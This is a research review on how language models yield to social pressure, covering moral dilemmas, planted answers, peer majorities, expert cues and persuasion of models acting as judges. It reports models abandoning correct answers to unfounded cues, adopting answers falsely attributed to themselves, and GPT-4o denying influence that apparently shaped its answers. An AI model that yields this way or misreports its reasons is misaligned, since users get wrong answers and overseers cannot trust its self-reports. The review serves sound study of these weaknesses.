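Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied moral disagreement with 78 dilemmas, such as whether a young adult or a parent of three should get the last hospital bed. Eight models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). For seven of them, Wang and Koch read the probability of each answer from the model's output. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the log-probability that the model gives to the digit *i*, then

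P(*i*) = e<sup>ℓ<sub>i</sub></sup> ÷ (e<sup>ℓ<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>ℓ<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>ℓ<sub>7</sub></sup>)

Comparing these probabilities before and after a message can reveal an effect even if the model's top answer stays the same. For example, the probability a model gives to the answer 5 might fall from 95% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't provide probabilities, so the researchers estimated its distribution from 20 answers.

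The first experiment varied how far the model's answer was from the one a short argument supported. The model saw its own earlier answer, then one or two sentences arguing for a position on the other side of the scale. When the two positions were at most two points apart, most models' average answers moved 30 to 50% of the way to the new position. When the positions were at least four points apart, the averages usually moved 7 to 24% of the way.

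Wang and Koch conclude that models accept nearby views and resist distant ones, but a model that moves a smaller share of a longer distance can move just as far. Qwen-3.7-Max moved half of a two-point distance and 21% of distances that averaged about five points, which is roughly one point each time. A distant argument can also weaken a view without replacing it. When the argument supported an answer four points away, Sonnet almost never adopted that answer, but the probability of its original answer fell by 35 percentage points.

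The second experiment added to the prompt an answer the model had not preferred, without any argument for it, and varied how the prompt introduced that answer. The table shows how often the added answer became more probable than the model's original one.

| Planted answer overtook the original (%) | "Your previous answer" | "The user's previous answer" | "Another AI assistant's previous answer" | "Some people have suggested" | "Consider position 3" |
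|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 | 29 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 | 36 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 | 47 | 90 |
| Phi-4 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 30 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 53 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41 | 13 | 14 | 28 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 54 |

Three models usually or nearly always adopted an answer that the prompt falsely described as their own. The word "your" mattered most. On a sample of 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 81% of the time when the prompt included "Note that your previous answer" and 13% of the time without "your". After adopting the planted answer and then receiving an argument for their original view, seven of the eight models still favoured the planted answer in 26 to 47% of cases, and Qwen2.5 did so in 86%.

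The phrase "Some people have suggested" comes closest to a claimed majority, though "some people" may be only a few. It had little effect on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet. In all eight models, the phrase had less effect than an instruction to consider the position and evaluate it carefully, which didn't mention any supporters.

Part of the effect of "some people" may come from mentioning an answer at all. When the planted answer was introduced with "An earlier response to this question was" on the 20-dilemma sample, GPT-5.4 adopted it 5% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 23%. With "some people" on the full set, the rates were 7% and 9%. The title of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) makes a similar claim about peer-pressure benchmarks in general. Experiments on majorities therefore need a control that mentions the same answer without attributing it to anyone.

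### One ally or none

In the third experiment, a model gave its answer and then read arguments from three peers, which were copies of the same model with assigned positions. Wang and Koch varied how many peers took the model's side, from all three (3:0) to none (0:3). They counted the model as conforming if the probability of its first answer ended below 50%. They did not include Sonnet in this experiment.

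| Conformity (%) by supporters and opponents | 3:0 | 2:1 | 1:2 | 0:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 52.2 |
| Phi-4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 55.8 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.2 | 65.5 | 85.1 | 93.0 |

Wang and Koch treat the first five models as more capable than the last two. The five mostly kept their answers against a two-to-one majority but gave them up much more often when all three peers disagreed. Even then, only GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max became less confident in their first answer on average, while DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini became more confident. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 gave up their answers as soon as they were outnumbered. With only two models in the weaker group, the difference could be due to something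 other than capability, and Wang and Koch note that capability and release date overlap in their sample.

GPT-4o conformed least when it had one ally against two opponents (1:2), even less than when all three supported it (3:0). Wang and Koch compare this with the effect of an ally in human experiments. But supporters only had to be on the same side of the scale, and could argue for a more extreme answer. A model that moved from 5 to 6 to join its supporters could therefore count as conforming, even though nobody had opposed it. This may explain much of the conformity at 3:0, and the rate at 1:2 may be low partly because the model wasn't drawn toward a more extreme answer in this way.

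The jump between 1:2 and 0:3 is also hard to attribute to unanimity, because when the last ally becomes an opponent, the model loses an argument for its view and gains one against it. To isolate the effect of the number of peers, an experimenter could compare one peer making all three opposing arguments with three peers making one each. If the model yielded equally often in both cases, the arguments would explain the result rather than the number of peers.

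### Voting on a fruit

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) left out any arguments for the majority's view and tried to make that view uninformative. A model played one of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt assigned it a "private preference" for one fruit and listed colleagues who all preferred the other. Votes were visible to everyone in one condition and secret in the other.

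The colleagues' opinions give a model the same information about the fruit whether or not its vote is public, so if it follows them more often when voting publicly, that information can't be the reason. Four of the six models did so: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.1 didn't, but it conformed much more when told that the vote would count in its performance review. Four models also conformed more when told that they would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

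Five of the six models followed the colleagues more often when the prompt said that they had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting.

Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference inside Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted the activations for a secret ballot from those for a public one, and the activations for uninformed colleagues from those for informed ones. The two vectors pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. This is weak evidence for two mechanisms of conformity. The prompts differed in content, so the vectors could differ even if neither change affected the model's vote.

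The evidence from the votes is better, but it has at least two explanations besides approval-seeking. The model is playing an employee, and in much of its training text, employees probably take more care not to annoy colleagues who can see their votes. The model could be imitating them. It could also treat the sentence about public votes or performance reviews as a hint about what the experimenter wants, since there is little other reason to include it.

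Going along with colleagues also isn't a mistake here, because the model's preference came only from a line in the prompt and letting others have the banana is considerate. A vote may also differ from the voter's judgment, since someone could vote to excuse the nurse to keep the peace and still think she did wrong.

A more convincing test would vary who sees the model's answer. The model could first give its own verdict on the nurse, then learn that six colleagues excuse her, with no reasons given. Its next answer would be visible either to those colleagues or only to another team, whose members all blame her. The model would know both teams' views in both conditions, so if it used the opinions only as evidence, it should give the same answer to either audience. If its answer moved towards the audience's view, it would be doing more than using the opinions as evidence. If it then returned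 to its original verdict in a secret ballot, that would match the human pattern of agreeing in public without being privately persuaded.

Even this result would show normative conformity only in the model's behaviour. It couldn't show whether the model wants acceptance or only imitates people who do, and the model's own account may not help. When Weng and colleagues asked models about answers that had apparently changed because of the group, GPT-4o's replies denied the influence in 241 of 258 cases, while Llama3-70B's acknowledged it in 160 of 254.

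### Comparing the effects

The studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. This table separates the designs that supply only opinions from the one that also supplies arguments.

| Study | What the model received | Arguments? | Moral question? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | One sentence about other people's blame | No | Yes | Verdicts shifted by 4.3 points |
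| Wang and Koch, second experiment | "Some people have suggested" | No | Yes | Planted answer overtook the original in 6 to 47% of cases |
| Wang and Koch, third experiment | Three opposing peers | Yes | Yes | 9 to 72 points more conformity than with three supporters |
| Weng and colleagues | Six peers' wrong answers | No | Mostly not | GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 15.5 points |
| Bito and colleagues | Colleagues' preferences | No | No | More conformity with public votes in four of six models |

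The largest effects on moral judgment come from the only design that included arguments. GPT-5.4 adopted the answer suggested by "some people" in 7% of cases, but abandoned its own answer in 60% after three peers had argued against it. Both tests used the same dilemmas, but the 60% reflects the peers' arguments as well as their number, and it counts a switch to any other answer. GPT-5.4 also abandoned its answer in 18% of cases when all three peers agreed with it, so the opposition accounts for at most about 42 of the 60 percentage points.

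Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment on ETHICS better isolates the effect of how many sources agree, because the sources gave answers without arguments. But nine friends had much less influence than nine experts, so the models weren't responding only to the number of sources. The sources were also unanimous, unlike most real majorities.

When opinion is divided, people respond to more than the number on each side. In some conditions of their experiment, Chen and colleagues showed participants how the online community had split and how certain each side was. Participants in the minority weakened their judgments less often when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. A claim that "most people think she did nothing wrong" leaves out both the size of the majority and its certainty. None of these experiments varied the two separately for a model judging a moral dispute.

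## Are moral judgments easier to sway with cues than factual ones?

Comparing separate studies can't show whether moral judgments are easier to sway than factual ones, because the studies used different cues and scored the answers differently. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, found higher persuasion rates on matters of opinion than on factual questions, but they counted smaller changes as persuasion on matters of opinion. An expert or a majority might still seem more likely to change a model's mind about whether the nurse did wrong than about the capital of Australia, since a reference book can answer only the second question.

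Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, attached the same cues to factual and moral questions. The 1,000 factual questions came from MMLU and from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The 2,000 moral questions came equally from the commonsense, deontology, justice and virtue sections of ETHICS. Every question had two options, A and B, and the benchmark label was A half the time.

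A note above the question named one of the options. According to the strongest expert cue, "award-winning authorities and leading experts" had declared this option the only correct one. The strongest majority cue described a near-unanimous consensus of respondents. The medium and weak forms used milder wording, and none of the notes gave a reason. Each note named the option that matched the benchmark label in one run and a different option in another. With three system prompts, there were 36 versions of each question, and nine models gave 972,000 responses in total.

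### Harmful and beneficial compliance

Kim and Flanigan also recorded each model's answer without a note. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of initially right answers that the model gave up when the note named the wrong option. The *beneficial compliance rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected when the note named the right option. Their main measure is the ratio of the two:

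compliance asymmetry = beneficial compliance rate ÷ harmful compliance rate

A ratio above 1 means the model accepts corrections more readily than errors. The table shows the results for the strongest cues and the standard prompt.

| | Facts: accuracy (%) | harmful (%) | beneficial (%) | ratio | Moral: accuracy (%) | harmful (%) | beneficial (%) | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 3.26 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 15.3 | 1.17 |
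| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 33.4 | 48.3 | 1.43 | 47.9 | 68.2 | 62.4 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.6 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 2.43 | 49.4 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2 | 47.1 | 60.6 | 1.32 | 50.3 | 38.2 | 36.5 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 0.97 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 62.2 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.0 | 67.9 | 71.1 | 1.05 | 53.4 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 1.11 |
| Mistral 24B | 74.3 | 25.1 | 54.5 | 2.25 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.01 |
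| Qwen3 14B | 71.2 | 29.3 | 21.7 | 0.75 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.8 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 0.85 | 49.7 | 36.0 | 39.7 | 1.12 |
| Average | 69.1 | 31.8 | 40.2 | 1.58 | 50.3 | 37.1 | 36.8 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models filter social pressure by its direction on factual questions but not on moral ones. They call this directional blindness and treat it as a distinct failure. Expert cues changed more answers than majority cues did on both kinds of question, but the ratio on moral questions was close to 1 for both cues.

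The factual average depends heavily on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral. Three of the nine models had factual ratios below 1, and the difference between the factual and moral ratios is barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.049). Kim and Flanigan's figures show higher harmful compliance on moral questions in seven of the nine models, although they write that it was higher in all nine. Of the two smallest Llama models, the 3B model gave up more right answers on moral questions, while the 1B model gave up far more on factual ones.

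### What the ratio measures

With only two options, both rates count how often the model switches to the option it didn't first choose after the note names that option. Nothing in the note distinguishes a true claim from a false one, so the ratio will exceed 1 only if the model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 factual and 1,000 moral questions. In each set, 600 answers are firmly held and 400 are loosely held. After a contrary cue, the model changes 10% of the firmly held answers and 60% of the loosely held ones.

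| Invented figures | Firm answers | Loose answers | Answers that flip | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, right at first | 500 | 200 | 170 of 700 | 24.3% |
| Factual, wrong at first | 100 | 200 | 130 of 300 | 43.3% |
| Moral, right at first | 300 | 200 | 150 of 500 | 30.0% |
| Moral, wrong at first | 300 | 200 | 150 of 500 | 30.0% |

The cue is equally powerful on factual and moral questions. It flips 300 answers in each set, and the model doesn't check which way the cue points in either. The ratio is 1.8 on the factual questions and 1.0 on the moral ones because most of the firm factual answers are right, but only half of the firm moral answers are.

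Real models that score 50.3% on moral questions are probably in much the same position as this one. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, its firmness is probably unrelated to them too, so we should expect a ratio near 1. Chance-level accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a model could be firm on the half it gets right and easily swayed on the half it gets wrong.

The factual results support this reading. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B scored 53.0% and 57.8% on factual questions, not far above chance, and their ratios on those questions were 1.05 and 0.97. The two Qwen3 models fit less well. Their factual accuracy was above 70% but their ratios were below 1, so their wrong answers seem to have been at least as firm as their right ones. TruthfulQA may be partly responsible, because a model that has learned a popular misconception can be quite confident in it.

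### Why was moral accuracy at chance?

ETHICS is too easy for its difficulty to explain a score of 50%. In one justice item, the speaker claims to deserve community service instead of jail for killing only two people instead of twenty. Bajaj and Tiganj's four models scored 61.7 to 86.7% on 300 ETHICS questions. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports about 96% for GPT-4.1 on short commonsense items, and *JETHICS* (2025) reports 94.3% for GPT-4o and 91.4% for GPT-4o-mini on a Japanese counterpart. GPT-4o also scored 80% on justice in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025). If it did that well on Kim and Flanigan's commonsense and justice items, it would have had to score about 10% on the other two parts to average 48.6%.

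Unusually difficult items are probably not the cause. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) used the benchmark's hard test sets, and GPT-4 still correctly judged 96% of individual justice statements, with similar solved examples in the prompt, and 92.5% of deontology statements. Some labels, though fewer than half, are disputable. For example, GPT-4 was marked wrong for denying that one bug in a hotel room entitles a guest to another room, but the correct answer depends on whether the bug is a housefly or a bedbug.

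The format of a question can matter much more. On long Reddit stories, GPT-4's accuracy was 60% when Rodionov and colleagues asked whether the author was an "asshole" and 78% when they asked whether the author did the right thing, though they tested only about 50 stories. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 71% on commonsense but 49.7% on deontology and 50.1% on justice. The last two scores didn't change at all when the researchers altered the model's internal activations by various amounts, which suggests that the model gave the same answer to nearly every item.

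Such a model may still have learned more than its score shows. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) rewrote ETHICS items as claims to mark true or false. One claim was that not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse for not preparing for a meeting. They then searched, without using human answers, for the set of labels that was most coherent according to the model. With this method, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B reached about 80% on deontology and justice.

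As a robustness check, Kim and Flanigan repeated their analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. Their published counts imply that about 1,350 of the 2,000 moral items met this condition, compared with about 360 if each model had answered by coin toss. But the models' answers to these moral items matched the benchmark label only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for the factual questions that passed the same filter.

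So the models weren't guessing at random on moral questions, but the answers they agreed on had no relation to the labels. They may have shared a preference for one letter, which would score 50% because the labels were evenly split between A and B, or they may have shared sensible moral judgments that didn't match the answer key, for example because a conversion step reversed some labels. It's hard to tell which, because Kim and Flanigan don't print a complete moral item. In either case, the 50.3% reflects how the study built or scored the questions more than what GPT-4o can judge.

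### Flips that don't need an answer key

The share of all answers that changed when the note named the other option doesn't depend on the labels. It is the average of harmful and beneficial compliance, weighted by the number of right and wrong first answers. Across models, it averaged about 34% on factual questions and 37% on moral ones. Llama 3.2 1B narrows the gap because it changed 69% of its factual answers and only 12% of its moral ones. Without it, the averages are about 29% and 40%.

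Moral answers were therefore somewhat easier to flip in most of these models. Part of the difference could come from how firmly the models held their answers in the first place. To address this, Kim and Flanigan sorted initially right answers by the probability that the model had given to its choice:

| Harmful compliance (%) by confidence in the first answer | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
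|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 57.7 | 45.3 | 39.5 | 19.3 |
| Moral | 19.6 | 39.9 | 46.8 | 41.2 |

Models gave up 41.2% of their most confident answers on moral questions and 19.3% on factual ones. This is the study's best evidence that moral judgments are easier to sway, and it doesn't rely on the ratio. If high confidence meant the same thing in both domains, greater uncertainty about moral questions couldn't explain the gap.

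There are several reasons to doubt this result. The analysis pools seven models and leaves out GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which were among the most resistant. The cases in different columns may also come from different models. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, often gave way on facts and rarely on moral questions, which is the pattern in the first column. In a model-by-model comparison, the gap at high confidence had p = 0.078, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level even with a one-sided test.

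The two rows also select answers differently. Restricting the factual row to right answers selects for questions the model knows, but the same restriction does almost nothing to select such questions in the moral row, where accuracy is at chance level. A fairer comparison would include every confident answer, right or wrong. If the models were favouring a particular letter on the moral items, their confidence was in the letter, and the flips are weak evidence about moral judgment.

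Kim and Flanigan also report neither a noise floor nor a control note that mentions an option without endorsing it.

### Reasoning first and judging independently

One of the three system prompts included instructions to give one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer and to ignore "irrelevant social noise". With this prompt, average harmful compliance rose from 37.1% to 50.7% on moral questions and from 31.8% to 47.4% on factual ones. Beneficial compliance on moral questions also rose, from 36.8% to 51.0%.

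The moral increase varied between models. Kim and Flanigan count seven models in which harmful compliance rose, but by their own figures it rose in six. Llama 3.2 1B went from 11.5% to 90.7%, and without it the average rise is about 5 points instead of 14. GPT-4o's increase, from 13.1% to 34.1%, is harder to dismiss. In a further test without a length limit, it gave up 56% of its initially correct moral answers after an expert cue, compared with 10% when it answered immediately.

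These results seem to conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that a thinking mode lowered persuasion rates on factual questions. A sentence or two of reasoning from a model without such a mode may not have the same effect as the longer reasoning that newer models are trained to produce. Reasoning may also have changed some answers on its own. A control in which the models reason without the note would show how often this happens.

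Kim and Flanigan had GPT-4o-mini classify 500 pieces of reasoning that ended in the wrong answer the note named. In 35% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer contradicted it, compared with 16% of the moral cases. In most of the other moral cases, the reasoning itself was flawed, as when a model argued that staying up late to help one's boss must be acceptable because it is common at work. Kim and Flanigan infer that the cue had affected the reasoning. But sorting good moral reasoning from bad requires a reliable answer key, so the doubts about the labels apply here too.

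The third prompt instructed the model to evaluate the question independently and to follow a consensus only if the evidence supported it. This lowered harmful compliance on moral questions in all nine models, from 37.1% to 16.3% on average, but beneficial compliance fell almost as much, from 36.8% to 17.2%. On factual questions, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 1.95. Kim and Flanigan see the moral result as a limitation of such instructions. But the notes contained no evidence, so a model that ignored the helpful ones was following the prompt.

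### Clear cases and hard cases

The difficulty of a moral question may matter more than the fact that it is moral. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this. It used 100 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, a dataset in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule. In one scenario, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. After a model chose an action, another model argued for the alternative in a four-turn conversation.

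Eight models each took both roles, persuading and being persuaded. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B were the easiest to persuade and changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. The models differed far more in how easily they gave way than in how well they persuaded. Longer conversations had slightly more effect. Persuasion increased violations most for the rule that the nurse broke, which is to keep promises. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B became more willing to break them.

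Huang and colleagues then tested clear-cut scenarios with Llama 3.1 70B as the persuader and Claude 3 Haiku as the target. The probability of an action changed by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.49 on the ambiguous scenarios. The persuader could offer reasons, so this is not a test of cues, and the study included no factual questions. But the large gap between the two sets of moral scenarios suggests that if models are swayed more on hard moral questions than on easy factual ones, the cause may be difficulty rather than morality.

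Newer models may also find different cases ambiguous. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios and found that recent releases from most developers leaned more firmly towards following the rule than older ones did. Stressing the consequences, describing suffering vividly or making the victim a relative still typically raised the probability of breaking the rule by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that leaned strongly towards the rule shifted about as much as those that didn't. Some of these additions are reasons rather than cues, since many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers.

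### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Kim and Flanigan's comparison on the models of late 2026. Of the nine models they tested, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models date from 2024, and six have 32 billion parameters or fewer, not counting GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size). Kumar and Chopra tested newer models, but only on factual questions. Wang and Koch added 17 factual questions to their study of moral dilemmas to test whether the distance between two positions had the same effect, not to compare how often models give way. The effect did not consistently recur on the factual questions.

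The next best comparison comes from Bajaj and Tiganj, whose models are somewhat newer and scored well above chance on ETHICS. When one expert and one language model took opposite sides, the expert's disagreement changed about 13% of answers on each of the two factual datasets and 21% on ETHICS. With nine unanimous sources, however, the expert label had a similar effect on all three datasets. The models were also less accurate on ETHICS to begin with, so they may have been less sure of those answers.

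Bajaj and Tiganj's data could also provide a better test of directional blindness. Because these models usually agreed with the ETHICS labels, they had the information needed to keep right answers more often than wrong ones. The individual answers are public, so another researcher could calculate harmful and beneficial compliance from them. A moral ratio near 1 would be much more surprising in models with 85% accuracy than in models at chance.

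A new experiment could match moral and factual questions by how consistently the model answers them, instead of relying on confidence scores. The researcher would ask the model each question 20 times without a cue, then pair questions with equally consistent answers. For example, if the model faulted the nurse in 18 of 20 runs, her dilemma would be paired with a factual question that it answered the same way 18 times. The researcher would then add to both questions either the same expert cue for the opposite answer or a neutral note mentioning that answer. Free-form replies would be better than lettered options because the model couldn't favour a particular letter and because, as Kumar and Chopra point out, they are closer to how people use these models. If the expert cue still flipped more moral answers than factual ones, weaker initial commitment would no longer be a likely explanation.

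## Do a model's biases as a judge predict how it can be persuaded?

If a model's biases as a judge carried over to conversation, developers could use existing tests of judges to learn which messages will sway a chatbot. The hypothesis has two forms. Across cues, those that sway judges most would also sway target models most. Across models, the most biased judges would also be the easiest targets to persuade. Evidence for the claim about cues doesn't establish the claim about models, as these invented figures show:

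| Invented effect of the cue (points) | Padding, as judge | Majority, as judge | Padding, as target | Majority, as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Model B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Model C | 8 | 18 | 2 | 12 |

The majority cue sways every model more than padding does, both when the model is judging and when it is being persuaded, so the ranking of the cues is the same in both roles. But model C is the most biased judge and also the hardest to persuade.

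A model's biases as a judge probably predict to some extent how it can be persuaded, because it uses the same weights in both roles and the cue is the same text. If training taught it to associate length with quality, that association could affect both the grades it gives and whether it changes its mind. Differences in ability could also produce a correlation. Zhao and colleagues found that models with weaker maths scores were generally easier to persuade, and the larger judges in the Qwen2.5 family had fewer biases. Weak models might therefore do badly in both roles without the same bias causing both failures.

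A model's biases as a judge might not predict how it can be persuaded, because a model being persuaded is defending its own answer to a user and may see only one side, while a judge can compare two texts. Its answers can also shift under pressure over several turns, which a judge that gives a single verdict doesn't face. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of verdicts that matched the user's view rose from 22% to 71% over the course of a direct conversation.

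### The same argument in two roles

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on the same arguments, both as judges and as targets of persuasion. They paired each model's answer to a multiple-choice question with another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one condition, a user presented that reasoning as a challenge to the model's answer. In another, the model saw both answers side by side and was asked to pick the more accurate one. In a third, the user gave no reasons and just wrote "The answer should be" followed by the other option.

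| Adopted the other answer (%) | As judge | User gives the full argument | User states only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 | 36.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.0 | 34.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.1 | 74.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1 | 37.6 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 86.0 | 97.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.6 | 65.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.4 | 77.9 | 98.1 |

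Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when a user argued for it. Kim and Khashabi don't report a correlation between the roles, but the first two columns give a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only eight models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.98. Among answers that were right at first, the correlation is 0.74.

This is the best evidence that models rank in a similar order in both roles, but it concerns whole arguments rather than cues such as length or tone. The way models were paired may also have exaggerated the similarity. Kim and Khashabi acknowledge that weaker models were more likely to face arguments from stronger ones, and better arguments should win more often in both roles.

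A model's results as a judge are a poor guide to *how often* a user can persuade it. DeepSeek-V3 chose the other answer in 32% of cases as a judge but accepted it in 83% when a user stated it. On average, "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" persuaded the models 53.8% of the time, compared with 84.5% for "The answer should be C." The models may have taken the second wording as an instruction to correct their answer, which a judge comparing two texts doesn't receive.

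### Models that decide legal cases

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used questions that are closer to moral disputes because they have no agreed answer. They came from 15 appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Deciding models, which included every advocate except GPT-4o, then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and decided who should win. The study used 20 deciding set-ups, mostly the same models with more or less reasoning.

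The advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, so a deciding model that ignored them would let each win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that result. If two advocates win *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of *n* cases against each other, then

pairwise persuadability = |*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>| ÷ 2*n*

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the score ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won 58 to 70% of cases. In the most uneven pairs, it won 63 to 91%. Every set-up's score was statistically significant. However, the formula counts any imbalance as persuasion, even one due to chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a model that ignored the arguments would still score about 0.04, so a score of 0.08 should be compared with 0.04 rather than zero.

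A model that sides with the better advocate may be responding to better points rather than showing a bias. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments from the real case, it beat the same model without them in all eight match-ups, though only one result was significant by itself. Legal content therefore had some effect. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Like the deciding models, both preferred GPT-5.1 overall. But the models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked it last. The models may have been responding to something that the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard.

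The number of arguments predicted the winner in 12 of the 20 set-ups. More arguments were associated with more wins in ten of these, and with fewer wins in the two Gemini 3 Pro set-ups. The effects were modest. Qwen3-8B with reasoning chose the side with more arguments 58.8% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so as little as 42.6% of the time. A simpler comparison of win rates was significant in only eight set-ups.

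These results don't show that adding arguments changes a verdict, because Suttle and Lillis didn't vary the number of arguments in otherwise matched texts. Claude wrote the most arguments per text (4.3 on average) and Gemini the fewest (3.5), so a preference for fewer arguments could be a preference for Gemini's style. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the most and least persuasive advocates, wrote almost the same number. Counting was also unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it, after two human annotators had agreed on the count for only one of 50 texts. The study didn't test length either, because every advocate had the same word limit.

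### The same models hearing one side

Suttle and Lillis also tested the set-ups with one-sided arguments. Each model first decided a case without hearing from either side, then read GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to its decision. The table shows six of the set-ups. The two-sided score is the more successful advocate's average lead over 50%.

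| | Two-sided: lead over 50% (points) | One-sided, fresh prompt: decisions changed (%) | One-sided, reply to own decision: decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 10.3 | 11 | 55 |
| GPT-5.1 (more reasoning) | 10.8 | 17 | 11 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 18.5 | 74 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 19.5 | 93 | 69 |
| Magistral Small | 10.9 | 86 | 92 |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 8.9 | 82 | 77 |

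Across all 20 set-ups, the two-sided score has a rank correlation of 0.41 with changes in the fresh prompt and 0.03 with changes after the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis don't report correlations, so these are calculated from the published figures. Even 0.41 could be due to chance, especially as set-ups that share a model aren't independent. The one-sided tests also used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

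The link is weak partly because a low two-sided score can mean either that a model holds to its own view of the case or that it can't tell which argument is stronger. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but swapping the order of the parties reversed 58% of its decisions, more than the 50% expected by chance. Suttle and Lillis suspect the same problem in Mistral and Magistral. Without these three set-ups, the correlations rise to 0.79 and 0.32, but this probably overstates the link because the worst-fitting cases were excluded after the results were known.

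The user's presence accounts for some of the remaining mismatch. Claude Sonnet changed 11% of its decisions when it read the argument in a fresh prompt and 55% when a user gave the same argument in reply to its decision. GPT-5.1 changed slightly fewer decisions when the argument came from a user. A test without the conversation would therefore miss much of what makes Claude Sonnet change its answer.

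### Authority among evaluators

Some evaluation systems have several models discuss two texts before choosing one, so each model is both a judge and a target of persuasion. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied such discussions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. One participant was called "General Public". The other had a role with formal power (such as a judge), personal standing (such as a mentor) or expertise (such as a specialist). Over 12 turns, the researchers tracked whether General Public came to share the other participant's initial verdict.

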